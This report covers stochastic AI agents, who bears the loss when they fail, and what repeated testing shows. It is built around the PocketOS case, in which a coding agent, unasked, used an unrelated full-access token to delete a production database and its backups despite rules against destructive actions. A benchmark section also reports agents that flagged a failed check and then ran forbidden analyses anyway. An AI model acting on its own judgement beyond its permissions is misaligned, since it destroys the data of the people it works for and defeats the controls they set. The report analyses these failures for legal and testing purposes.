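# Verification, liability and auditability for AI agents whose behaviour varies between runs

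## How an agent's behaviour varies and who can be asked to pay

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans steps and acts through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Firms use agents to answer customers, pay refunds, place orders, trade and write to databases. Given the same task, the same agent can take different steps and reach different results from one run to the next, which is called stochastic execution. This makes it harder to test a product before relying on it, to know what records will stand up in a dispute, and to decide who bears the loss when something goes wrong.

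Unlike chatbots, agents take actions. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) compares language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and agents to autopilots, which pursue a goal on the user's behalf. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but if an agent issues a refund by mistake, the money has already left the bank account.

An online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The language model receives the message, the shop's instructions and a list of available tools, and it produces structured text that names one tool and the details to pass to it, called arguments. Ordinary program code then looks up the order and returns the result to the model, which produces the next call, perhaps a refund of $80 to the card on file. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. A run is one complete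 attempt at a task.

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, makes the same distinction between the model, which plans, and the tools, which are usually deterministic code that always gives the same output for the same input. A $200 limit in the refund tool's code will stop a $500 refund on every run, but the same limit in the model's instructions will work only on runs where the model follows them.

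### Four sources of variation

The most familiar source is random sampling. At each position in a text, a language model computes a score for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token *i* has score *z_i*, its probability at temperature *T* is:

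P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model is choosing between only two tokens, "approve" with a score of 2 and "escalate" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it produces "approve" 73% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and close to zero it practically always does. Customers of some leading models can no longer set the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7*, a guide from a gateway to many suppliers' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. According to LiteLLM's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation of a similar gateway, OpenAI rejects requests that set a temperature for that model.

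A single different token can lead an agent to make a different tool call, which returns different information, and every later step builds on that information. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave 200 research questions to agents built on four models, ten times each, and counted the distinct sequences of actions. The average ranged from 2.3 per question for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. On half of the questions given to Llama, the runs first diverged at the second step.

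Small numerical differences remain even without sampling. Computers round numbers, so adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on which other customers' requests the server is processing at the time. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, these small differences can change which one scores higher. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that runs still differed with the temperature set to zero.

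An agent's behaviour can also vary because its environment changes. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, firms migrate databases, change data formats and update tools. An agent that worked last month may therefore fail today. Agents also change their own environment: after one run refunds an order, the next run reads a different database. Mehta excluded such changes from the experiment by giving the agents search tools over a fixed set of documents. A shop can't keep its environment fixed, so figures from such experiments probably understate the variation it will see.

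Suppliers also change the model itself, often without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect this. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (the addresses through which customers' software reaches a model) and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities fluctuate around a stable average, so a lasting shift in the average suggests that something has changed. The researchers flagged 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. They could not confirm any, and the method does not distinguish a new model from new hardware. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details and two did not reply. The method also requires endpoints that disclose probabilities, and most do not. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in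 LLM APIs* (2026) describes a later method that needs only the output text.

Some suppliers offer snapshots, fixed versions of a model that a customer can choose by name. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* says that snapshots keep behaviour consistent, but it lists only the general name, gpt-6-astra. Even when the model is fixed, the product around it can change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in the company's coding agent in March and April 2026 to three product changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. The model sold directly to developers was unaffected. Anthropic had told users about the first change. It took more than a week to find the bug. Random variation can hide a real change, and the company at first had trouble telling the complaints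 from normal variation in user feedback.

### Consistent errors and varied successes

An agent's behaviour can vary between runs without causing an error. A refund agent might check the delivery record before the payment record on Monday and after it on Tuesday, and pay the correct $80 both times. An agent that misreads a 30-day return window as 30 working days will make the same wrong payment on every run, even if a tester repeats the task ten times.

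Both patterns turn up in Mehta's data. Disagreement between runs was a useful warning: where an agent followed at most two sequences of actions it was right 82–87% of the time, against 41–65% where it followed four or more. Yet on 5.5–10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent was consistent and wrong, and on 8–38% it varied widely while most of its runs reached the right answer. Consistent mistakes made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors and only 25% of Llama's. Claude was the steadiest of the four models, and disagreement between runs was least informative about its failures. (The share of consistent errors is probably somewhat overstated, since the automatic marking rejected some correct answers over details such as "and" for "&".)

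This limits what a firm can gain by running an agent several times. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by two percentage points at most. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed worked better. It brought three of the four models to 87–88% accuracy, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. In a shop, those requests would go to a human.

Which part of the behaviour varies also matters. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports on 1,140 runs by six models, in which agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order but varied the arguments. On those tasks, the differences in arguments were not significantly related to success. This offers the shop little reassurance, because its refund tool takes the amount of money as its argument. In Rabanser and colleagues' simulated customer-service tasks, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for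 every model.

### The parties

An agent is not a legal person and has no assets, so a claim for compensation must be made against a human or a firm. IMDA sorts the candidates into seven roles, which apply to the refund agent as follows.

| Party | Part in the refund agent | What it mainly controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model | Training data, safety testing, the model's general tendencies |
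| Tooling provider | Supplies the code that looks up orders and sends payments | How each tool works, its security and access controls |
| Platform provider | Runs the platform on which others build agents | Terms of use, security of the platform |
| System provider | Builds the refund agent and sells it to shops | Instructions to the model, choice of tools, approval features |
| Deployer | The shop | Permissions, choice of task, human oversight |
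| End user | An employee who gives the agent work | Requests, and approvals where the system calls for them |
| Third party | Someone with no contract with the firm responsible, such as a stranger whose card the agent charges by mistake | Almost nothing |

The roles are archetypes, and one company can fill several. A shop that builds its own agent is both system provider and deployer. The customer with the broken kettle has a contract with the shop but normally none with the firms further up the chain, so the customer is a third party to those firms. Typically, the model developer shapes how the agent behaves in general but cannot see what a given shop will use it for, while the shop knows the use but has little control over the model.

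### Three grounds for a claim

A contract lets the parties agree in advance who will bear which loss. IMDA gives the example of a company whose staff review its agent's purchases only once a week; the company could negotiate a right to reverse any purchase within a week. But the stronger side usually writes the terms, and these often include a liability cap, which limits what the other side can recover, in many cases to the fees it has paid. Contracts also ordinarily bind and protect only the people who made them, a rule called privity, so the stranger whose card was wrongly charged cannot rely on the shop's agreement with its supplier.

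A victim can sue for negligence without having a contract with the defendant. The victim must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the loss, and that the loss was not too remote a consequence. How much care is reasonable with an agent, and which of its actions a firm should have foreseen, are in dispute. If everyone involved took reasonable care and the loss happened anyway (a residual loss), the negligence claim fails and the victim goes uncompensated.

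Strict liability applies without proof of carelessness. The classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. Some members of IMDA's working group saw a parallel with an agent that behaves unexpectedly, while others were wary of classing agents with dangerous things. Strict liability also covers defective products, but in Britain this probably doesn't include a refund agent. The law firm Burges Salmon explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers AI only inside physical products such as robots, and that pure software is unlikely to count as "goods".

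All of these grounds require a link between what the defendant did and the loss. The usual test is but-for causation, meaning that the loss would not have happened without the act. The main English guidance is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 statement by legal experts that does not bind the courts. According to Burges Salmon, the taskforce sees no particular difficulty in applying the test to AI in general, but the Law Gazette reported a warning from the taskforce that "liability gaps" may emerge where claimants cannot prove what caused an autonomous system's decision.

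When an agent's behaviour varies between runs, such proof becomes a matter of probabilities. Suppose the shop carelessly left out a check that would have cut the rate of bad refunds from four in 1,000 to one in 1,000. The check would have prevented about three in four of the bad refunds, so its absence more likely than not caused any given one, which meets the ordinary civil standard. If the check would have cut the rate only from four to three, it would have prevented about one in four, and a given victim would probably lose even though the shop was just as careless. English law has an exception for defendants who materially increased a risk, which Burges Salmon mentions as one way round such difficulties, but it is unclear whether a court would extend it to a refund agent.

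### The refund agent in figures

The figures in this example are invented but plausible. The shop's agent handles 10,000 requests a year and errs on 0.5% of them. Each of these 50 errors costs $80, for an expected loss of $4,000 a year. Each request also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an error costing $500,000, such as refunding a whole season's orders at once. That adds an expected 0.1 errors a year, or $50,000. The rare error therefore accounts for about 93% of the total expected loss of $54,000 a year.

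The shop will learn very little about that larger part from experience. The chance of at least one $500,000 error in a given year is about 9.5%, so in roughly nine years out of ten the shop will lose only around $4,000 and the agent will seem cheap to run. A trial of 1,000 requests would reveal about five small errors but would have a 99% chance of missing the large one. Halving the rate of small errors saves $2,000 a year on average, while halving the chance of the large one saves $25,000. Who pays also matters more for the large error, because the shop can absorb fifty $80 losses but a single $500,000 loss could close it.

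For any real loss of this kind, we need to find out what the firms involved tested before they let the agent act, what they recorded of its actions and of the model version and instructions behind them, and who paid in the end.

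## The PocketOS database deletion and the limits of supplier contracts

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live production database, which those firms relied on, in nine seconds. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS rented its storage from Railway, a cloud host. In IMDA's scheme of roles, PocketOS was the deployer, Anysphere the system provider and Anthropic the model developer, while Railway came closest to a tooling provider.

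### How the agent deleted the database

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted on X the following day, is the fullest account. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. When it found that some login details did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of storage. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.

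To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that authorises a program to send commands to a service. The agent found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account and could be used to delete volumes. The agent sent a single delete command with the volume's identifier, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.

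Deleting the volume erased both the live data and the backups stored on it. The most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Euronews (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a short AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, gives 30. The founder's post supports a slightly different reading. Crane wrote that Railway still could not say, more than 30 hours after the deletion, whether it could recover the data, but by then PocketOS had restored the old backup and its customers were working again with large gaps in their records.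 Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The disruption lasted about three days, although three months of records had at first seemed permanently lost.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, though some reports give the wrong date. Writing on Saturday 25 April, Crane placed it "yesterday afternoon", and he described 23 April as the day before the incident. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page also gives 24 April. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

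Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Crane is the only first-hand source for what happened before that command, including the task, the mismatch, the unrelated file and the safety rules that PocketOS had given the agent. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Anysphere or Anthropic. Crane also published the agent's written "confession", but it is weak evidence of the cause because a model composes such an explanation after the event.

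The two accounts conflict on tokens and backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token carries full authority. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already create tokens limited to one project or environment, but conceded that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. On backups, Crane cited a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway also keeps off-site disaster copies for every customer, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. The recovery suggests that Railway was right about the backups, but PocketOS could not access the off-site copies itself, and for more than a day Railway could not tell it whether they would help.

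### Where the contracts put the loss

Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers. The lawyers would have started with the contracts. PocketOS bought Cursor from Anysphere and storage from Railway, while Anysphere bought access to Claude from Anthropic.

It isn't public which terms PocketOS had accepted. Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* covers larger Cursor customers, and its *Terms of Service* cover customers without such an agreement, who accept the terms by using the product. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) dates from January, before the incident, but PocketOS may have been on a smaller plan. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to firms that buy directly from Anthropic.

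The Anysphere and Anthropic terms below are those of autumn 2026 and may differ from the April versions. Anysphere's business agreement now also protects SpaceXAI, part of the group that struck a deal for Cursor in June (Fortune, 2026), so at least that clause has almost certainly changed since April.

| | Anthropic | Anysphere, business agreement | Anysphere, click-through terms | Railway, enterprise agreement |
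|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about how the service performs | None | Works substantially as its documentation describes | None | Reasonable efforts to reach 99.5% availability |
| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue and data | Indirect losses; lost data, revenue and profits, even if direct | Indirect losses, including lost profits and goodwill | Indirect losses; lost profits and revenue; loss or recovery of data |
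| Cap | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 6 months or $100, whichever is greater | Fees for the previous 12 months |
| Stated exception for gross negligence | None | Lifts the cap only | None | Lifts the cap and the exclusions |
| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | None | US intellectual property claims |

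An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually from claims by outsiders. The indemnities in the table would help a customer whose AI-written code infringed someone's copyright, but none of them covers losses from an agent deleting a database.

An exclusion removes a whole type of loss from the claim, and the cap then limits what remains. For PocketOS the exclusions matter more, because most of its loss was missing data and the business that depended on it. A court might refuse to enforce some of these clauses, and Anysphere and Anthropic allow for this by limiting their liability only as far as the law permits.

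Under both sets of Anysphere's terms, a customer who turns on any Cursor feature that runs the agent's code without human review also accepts all the risks, including data loss. Crane did not say whether PocketOS had turned on such a feature. The business agreement also requires customers to keep their own backups. Before the incident, Schneider (2025) had noted in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* that Anysphere had added a clause making users bear all risks of relying on the model's suggestions.

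The customer's best argument under the business agreement probably rests on the promise that Cursor will perform substantially as documented. Crane quoted Cursor's documentation as saying that its guardrails "can stop" tool calls that might destroy a production environment. If PocketOS had those guardrails switched on and they failed, Anysphere may have broken its promise. Anysphere could answer that "can stop" does not mean "will always stop". Even if PocketOS won that point, the exclusions and the cap would still apply.

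Proof of gross negligence, meaning carelessness far beyond the ordinary, could lift the cap. Crane's post offers some support for such a claim. It says that Railway's users had asked for narrower tokens for years, and that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team had acknowledged a critical bug in a mode that is supposed to stop the agent from acting without approval. Railway would point to the narrower tokens it did offer. A successful claim would be worth more against Railway than against Anysphere, because gross negligence lifts both the cap and the exclusions in Railway's agreement but only the cap in Anysphere's. On the wording alone, a grossly negligent Anysphere would still owe nothing for lost data or profits.

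Railway gives enterprise customers credits for downtime, but the credit here would be small. April has 720 hours, so 30 hours of downtime leaves availability at 95.8%, which earns a credit of 25% of one month's fee. Railway would owe even that only if the outage counted as a defect in its service, and it could reply that the service worked normally and executed a valid command.

PocketOS used Claude through Cursor, so it probably had no contract with Anthropic. It could try to sue Anthropic for negligence, perhaps without facing a cap, because Anysphere's current agreement extends its liability limits only to its affiliates, and Anthropic is not one of them. PocketOS would still have to prove that Anthropic owed it a duty of care and that a reasonably careful developer would have produced a model that behaved differently. Courts are also generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial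 losses in negligence cases where the parties have no contract. The EU's product liability rules would not help, because they compensate individuals, not firms that lose business.

The rental firms were in a similar position with all three suppliers. If a rental firm sued Railway, the cap on Railway's liability would not limit the claim, because the firm had never agreed to one. But under the enterprise agreement, PocketOS would have to reimburse Railway for any such claim that resulted from PocketOS's negligence, such as leaving a powerful token in an ordinary file. The cap does not apply to that duty. PocketOS could therefore owe Railway an unlimited sum, while Railway would owe PocketOS at most a year's fees for the same incident unless Railway had been grossly negligent.

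### A $500,000 loss against twelve months' fees

Suppose the refund agent from the previous section makes its rare $500,000 error, and the shop pays the system provider $1,000 a month under a contract that caps liability at twelve months' fees. Even if the provider admits that it broke the contract and no exclusion applies, the shop recovers at most $12,000, or 2.4% of the loss, and bears at least $488,000 itself. With a six-month cap, it would recover at most $6,000. The twelve-month cap would cover the whole loss only if the shop paid nearly 42 times as much for the agent.

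Now suppose the same $500,000 loss comes from a deleted database. Lost data and lost subscriptions account for $450,000, and the remaining $50,000 pays for temporary staff who answer customers by hand. An exclusion like Anysphere's prevents the shop from recovering any of the $450,000, and the cap limits recovery of the $50,000 to $12,000. If the shop had negotiated a $1 million cap but kept the exclusion, it would recover $50,000. A buyer who wants protection against data loss therefore has to change both clauses.

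The cap also weakens the provider's financial reason to prevent the error. The shop expects 0.1 such errors a year, with an expected annual cost of $50,000. Under the twelve-month cap, the provider expects to pay $1,200 of that and the shop $48,800. Suppose a new approval step for unusually large refunds would halve the risk. Across 1,000 identical shops, it would prevent $25 million in losses a year but save the provider only $600,000. If the step costs $1 million a year to run for all the shops, the provider loses money by adding it, counting only the savings on its own liability.

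Suppliers have other reasons to act. Railway changed its deletion command within days, under heavy public criticism and without a court order. But an ordinary mistaken refund won't attract enough attention to bring criticism on that scale.

### The suppliers' case and the customer's case

The suppliers can argue that the customer controls the decisions that matter most. PocketOS created the token, left it where the agent could read it and gave the agent access to a machine that held it. It also decided what to back up and where. Railway's *Backups*, a documentation page from before the incident, explains that customers can schedule daily, weekly or monthly copies, although on Crane's account those copies would have been on the same volume. Railway also warns customers in its enterprise terms not to make its service the only place they keep their data. Only the customer knows what its data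 is worth, and Anthropic or Anysphere may see little difference between a command to delete an empty test volume and one that will put a company out of business.

Suppliers also argue that unlimited liability would raise prices. In the example above, a provider that accepted it would take on expected losses of $50,000 a year from the large error alone, in return for $12,000 in fees. To break even, it would have to charge about five times as much, and shops with good safeguards would be paying for the carelessness of others. The same model also serves many thousands of customers, so a single defect could produce many claims at once.

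The customer can reply that it cannot change the model or the interface. Users already had 48 hours to undo deletions made through Railway's website, while deletions through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab reported that Railway has now added the same delay to the API. PocketOS could have been more careful with its token, but it could not add that delay itself.

PocketOS also could not retrain Claude or rewrite Cursor. According to Crane, both Cursor's standard instructions and PocketOS's own project rules told the agent to avoid destructive actions, and neither prevented the deletion. Like a refund limit written only in the prompt, these rules depended on the model following them. Customers also face changes they did not ask for. Fortune (2026) reported that the decline in Anthropic's own coding agent that spring lasted weeks, during which users could complain but not repair the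 product. Under its click-through terms, Anysphere may change Cursor at any time without notice and accepts no liability for doing so.

The suppliers have a stronger case on backups than on the deletion command. An independent backup with another company would have protected PocketOS against a fire or a hacker as well as an agent, and firms knew to keep one long before AI agents existed. But an instant, irreversible deletion command is a hazard to every customer, including those who don't know it exists, and Railway could remove it for all of them. A fair division of the loss would probably give both companies a share, but the standard terms leave almost all of it with the customer, regardless of how much each company was at fault.

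### What buyers negotiate

The differences between Anysphere's two sets of terms suggest how much bargaining power helps a customer. A firm with the business agreement gets a liability cap of twelve months' fees, compared with six for other users. It also gets the promise about documentation, cover for intellectual property claims, and an assurance that changes to the service will not materially reduce it. A large buyer can also write its own conditions into the order form, which overrides the standard terms where the two conflict. A small firm that signs up online has little chance of doing so.

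Buyers with that leverage commonly start by negotiating the cap. They may ask for a multiple of the annual fee, or for a "super-cap", a separate and much higher limit on specified losses such as data loss. For the shop, a cap of five times the annual fee would raise the maximum recovery from $12,000 to $60,000, which is only 12% of a $500,000 loss. A fixed sum based on the damage the agent could do protects the buyer better than any plausible multiple of the fee.

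Some buyers also want an indemnity for the agent's actions. With one, PocketOS could have passed rental firms' claims on to Anysphere. It is hard to define which actions an indemnity should cover. The agent used a valid token to send a permitted command, so an indemnity for "unauthorised access" might not have applied. Wording that covers actions contrary to the buyer's instructions would protect the buyer better, but a supplier will resist it because it cannot foresee what every customer will tell an agent to do. Insurance may cover some of the losses that the supplier refuses to cover.

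Where the supplier will not pay for a loss, the buyer can try to make the loss reversible. IMDA's example does this for shopping with a one-week right to reverse purchases. Railway's 48-hour delay now does much the same for deleted data, and small customers get it without negotiating. Such protection works only if someone notices the mistake in time, and it is harder to obtain for payments, because the money may have moved to someone else.

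Suppliers are rewriting their terms too. In a notice reposted on a web-hosting forum, the cloud host Vercel told customers it had updated its terms to clarify "shared responsibility" for actions that AI tools, including those from other companies, take on their accounts. Buyers should check whether such a clause makes them responsible for everything an agent does with a valid token. Railway already holds enterprise customers responsible for all use of the access it gives them.

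Buyers also ask for audit rights, which let them inspect the supplier's test results and security controls and obtain its records after an incident. Without these rights, a customer in PocketOS's position may have only its own files and the agent's explanation to work from. Anysphere's business agreement provides for 30 days' notice when a change to the contract materially affects the customer, but has no such provision for a change of model. A buyer can ask for the same notice before the supplier replaces the model, and for the right to stay on the old version in the meantime. It can then test the new model on its own tasks during the notice period, though it will have to decide how many runs are enough.

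## Princeton's reliability study and what repeated testing can show

A firm choosing an agent usually starts with its score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks marked in a fixed way. Most published scores give the share of tasks the agent got right, often from a single attempt at each. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that this figure leaves out much of what matters once an agent acts alone. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and found reliability had risen far less than accuracy.

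The team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench ("tau-bench") is closer to the refund agent because it simulates a customer service desk where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26. Each agent attempted each task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it. The team then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, injected tool faults and changed data formats. Agents rated their own confidence after finishing, and a language model checked the transcripts for broken rules.

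### Twelve measures of reliability

| Dimension | What the team measured | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions and similar costs | Two customers with the same broken kettle get the same answer |
| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, when data formats change and when someone rewords the instructions | The agent tries again when the order system times out |
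| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score | The agent's confidence helps staff decide which refunds to check |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are | The agent refunds the wrong amount |

An agent is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence on its successes than on its failures. The Brier score combines the two by averaging the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

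Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Calibration improved, and the newest models broke fewer rules. But consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled failing tools well, but some still did worse when the team reworded a request without changing its meaning.

The formula for outcome consistency is:

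C = (1/T) Σ_t (2p_t − 1)²

Here *T* is the number of tasks and *p_t* is the share of runs that succeeded on task *t*. A yes-or-no result with success rate *p* has a variance of p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the agent got the same result every time.

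Two agents that are both right 60% of the time can have very different consistency scores. An agent that succeeds on the same 60% of tasks every time scores 1, while one that succeeds three times out of five on every task scores 0.04. A business could send the first agent's weak tasks to a human, but the second agent has no particular set of weak tasks to send. Testing with five runs also slightly overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. An agent whose results were as random as coin tosses would score 0.2 on average, because five tosses often split four to one or all land the same way.

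The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because severe violations are rare and an average would hide them. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 on each of the other three dimensions and does something catastrophic on 1% of tasks. Its safety score would be 0.99, so including safety would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85.

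Even on its own, the safety score is a poor fit for the refund agent. It gives minor violations a weight of 0.25 and severe ones a weight of 1. The agent makes $80 errors on 0.5% of requests and a $500,000 error on 1 in 100,000. The $80 errors would therefore count 125 times as much in total, although the large error accounts for most of the expected loss. A shop would do better to weight violations by their cost.

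Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is worth testing separately because current models are far from perfect. They accept the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway only for a perfect agent, which is always consistent because it is always right. A bigger problem is the study's small scale, with only 26 customer service tasks and one agent design per benchmark. Its safety results also depend on a language model's judgement. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a plain AI judge missed 44% of the safety violations that they detected by also using fixed checks and server logs.

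### Why ten runs settle little

τ-bench also introduced a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass^k is simply p^k. An agent that is right 90% of the time has a 43% chance of getting eight attempts in a row right. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits work such as programming, where someone can test several attempts and keep the best. A shop can't issue eight refunds and keep the best one, so pass^k is the more useful figure for it.

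In practice nobody knows *p*, and testers have to estimate it. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 runs out of 10. The obvious estimate of pass^8 is 0.8^8, or 16.8%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain why this method gives answers that are too high on average: once a rate is raised to the eighth power, overestimates add more than underestimates take away. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With *c* successes in *n* runs, it is:

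C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten, and only one of them picks out the eight successes. The estimate is therefore 1/45, or 2.2%.

"Unbiased" only means that the estimate would be right on average if the tester repeated the whole set of runs many times. A single estimate can be far off. Seven successes in ten runs would have given an estimate of zero, nine would have given 20% and ten would have given 100%. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 44% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval), which puts pass^8 between 0.2% and 82%.

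Testing many tasks helps, because some of these errors cancel out in the average. The tester has to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging, because agents with the same overall success rate can differ in pass^k. Of the two agents that are right 60% of the time, the one that always succeeds on the same tasks has a pass^8 of 60%, and the other has 1.7%.

### Separating tasks from runs

Chance also affects comparisons between agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents on 500 software repair tasks, using 12 combinations of model, surrounding program and temperature. They ran each combination ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between the same agent's best and worst scores across the 500 tasks was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even at a temperature of zero. A three-point improvement that a supplier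 reports from one run per task may therefore be due to chance.

It's tempting to solve this by running the same tasks many more times, but that only deals with part of the uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu's method, published in November 2026, splits the uncertainty in an average success rate into two parts:

Variance = τ²/M + q/(M × N)

*M* is the number of tasks and *N* is the number of runs per task. τ² measures how much the true success rate varies from task to task, and *q* is the average variance between runs of the same task. More tasks shrink both parts, but more runs per task shrink only the second.

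Their worked example uses simulated results for 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating these as 400 independent results gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The correct figure is 7.3, which widens the 95% interval from about ±5 points to about ±14. Even unlimited runs of those 20 tasks would leave a standard error of about 7 points, whereas running 400 different tasks once each would reduce it to about 2.5. A shop that wants to know its agent's average success rate should therefore test as many different requests as it can, with some repeated runs to find the requests where the agent's results vary.

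### Results for current models

The largest set of repeated runs on office work comes from *One Success Isn't Reliability* by Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at Microsoft. They gave agents 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims, and ran each task 20 times. A program checked the final state of the database, so an agent that changed the wrong record failed even if its message to the customer sounded right.

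| Model | Success on one attempt | Tasks solved on all 20 attempts | Share of successes that came from those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

The last column follows from the other two. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 differ by nine points on a single attempt and by 30 points over twenty attempts. Most of Claude's successes came from tasks it solved every time, which makes it easier to decide what to let it do. Qwen solved 89% of the tasks at least once, so a buyer who saw only its best attempts would badly overrate it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3% of single attempts overall and 72% in retail, where Claude Opus 5 reached 81%.

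*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 97 industrial data analysis tasks, running each model three times per task. Depending on the model, agents solved 23–37% of the tasks at least once and 10–29% all three times. The study also included pairs of cases that differed only in their data. In one case a preliminary check passed and the agent should have continued, while in the other the check failed and it should have stopped or changed course. Agents made the right choice 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should not, a weakness that matters for any agent that has to refuse requests.

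In 174 cases the agent correctly reported the failed check and then ran the forbidden analysis anyway. Running the analysis counted as an error even if the agent ignored the result. Experts who read a sample of the final reports were more lenient and judged about half of the decisions to stop or change course correct. When the researchers told agents that stopping counted as finishing the job, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on those decisions rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy on decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 17% to 44% without a loss of accuracy on decisions to continue. A shop can use the same method by testing the same refund request twice, once just inside the 30-day window and once just outside it.

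Clearer instructions can make an agent more reliable. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. An agent built on the older GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. In a separate test with three attempts per task, rewriting the instructions to state exactly what counted as success raised the share solved every time from 45% to 58%. The researchers took those details from the marking program, which a shop won't have. Removing the randomness from sampling helped two of the three smaller models tested and made the third worse.

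### The rule of three

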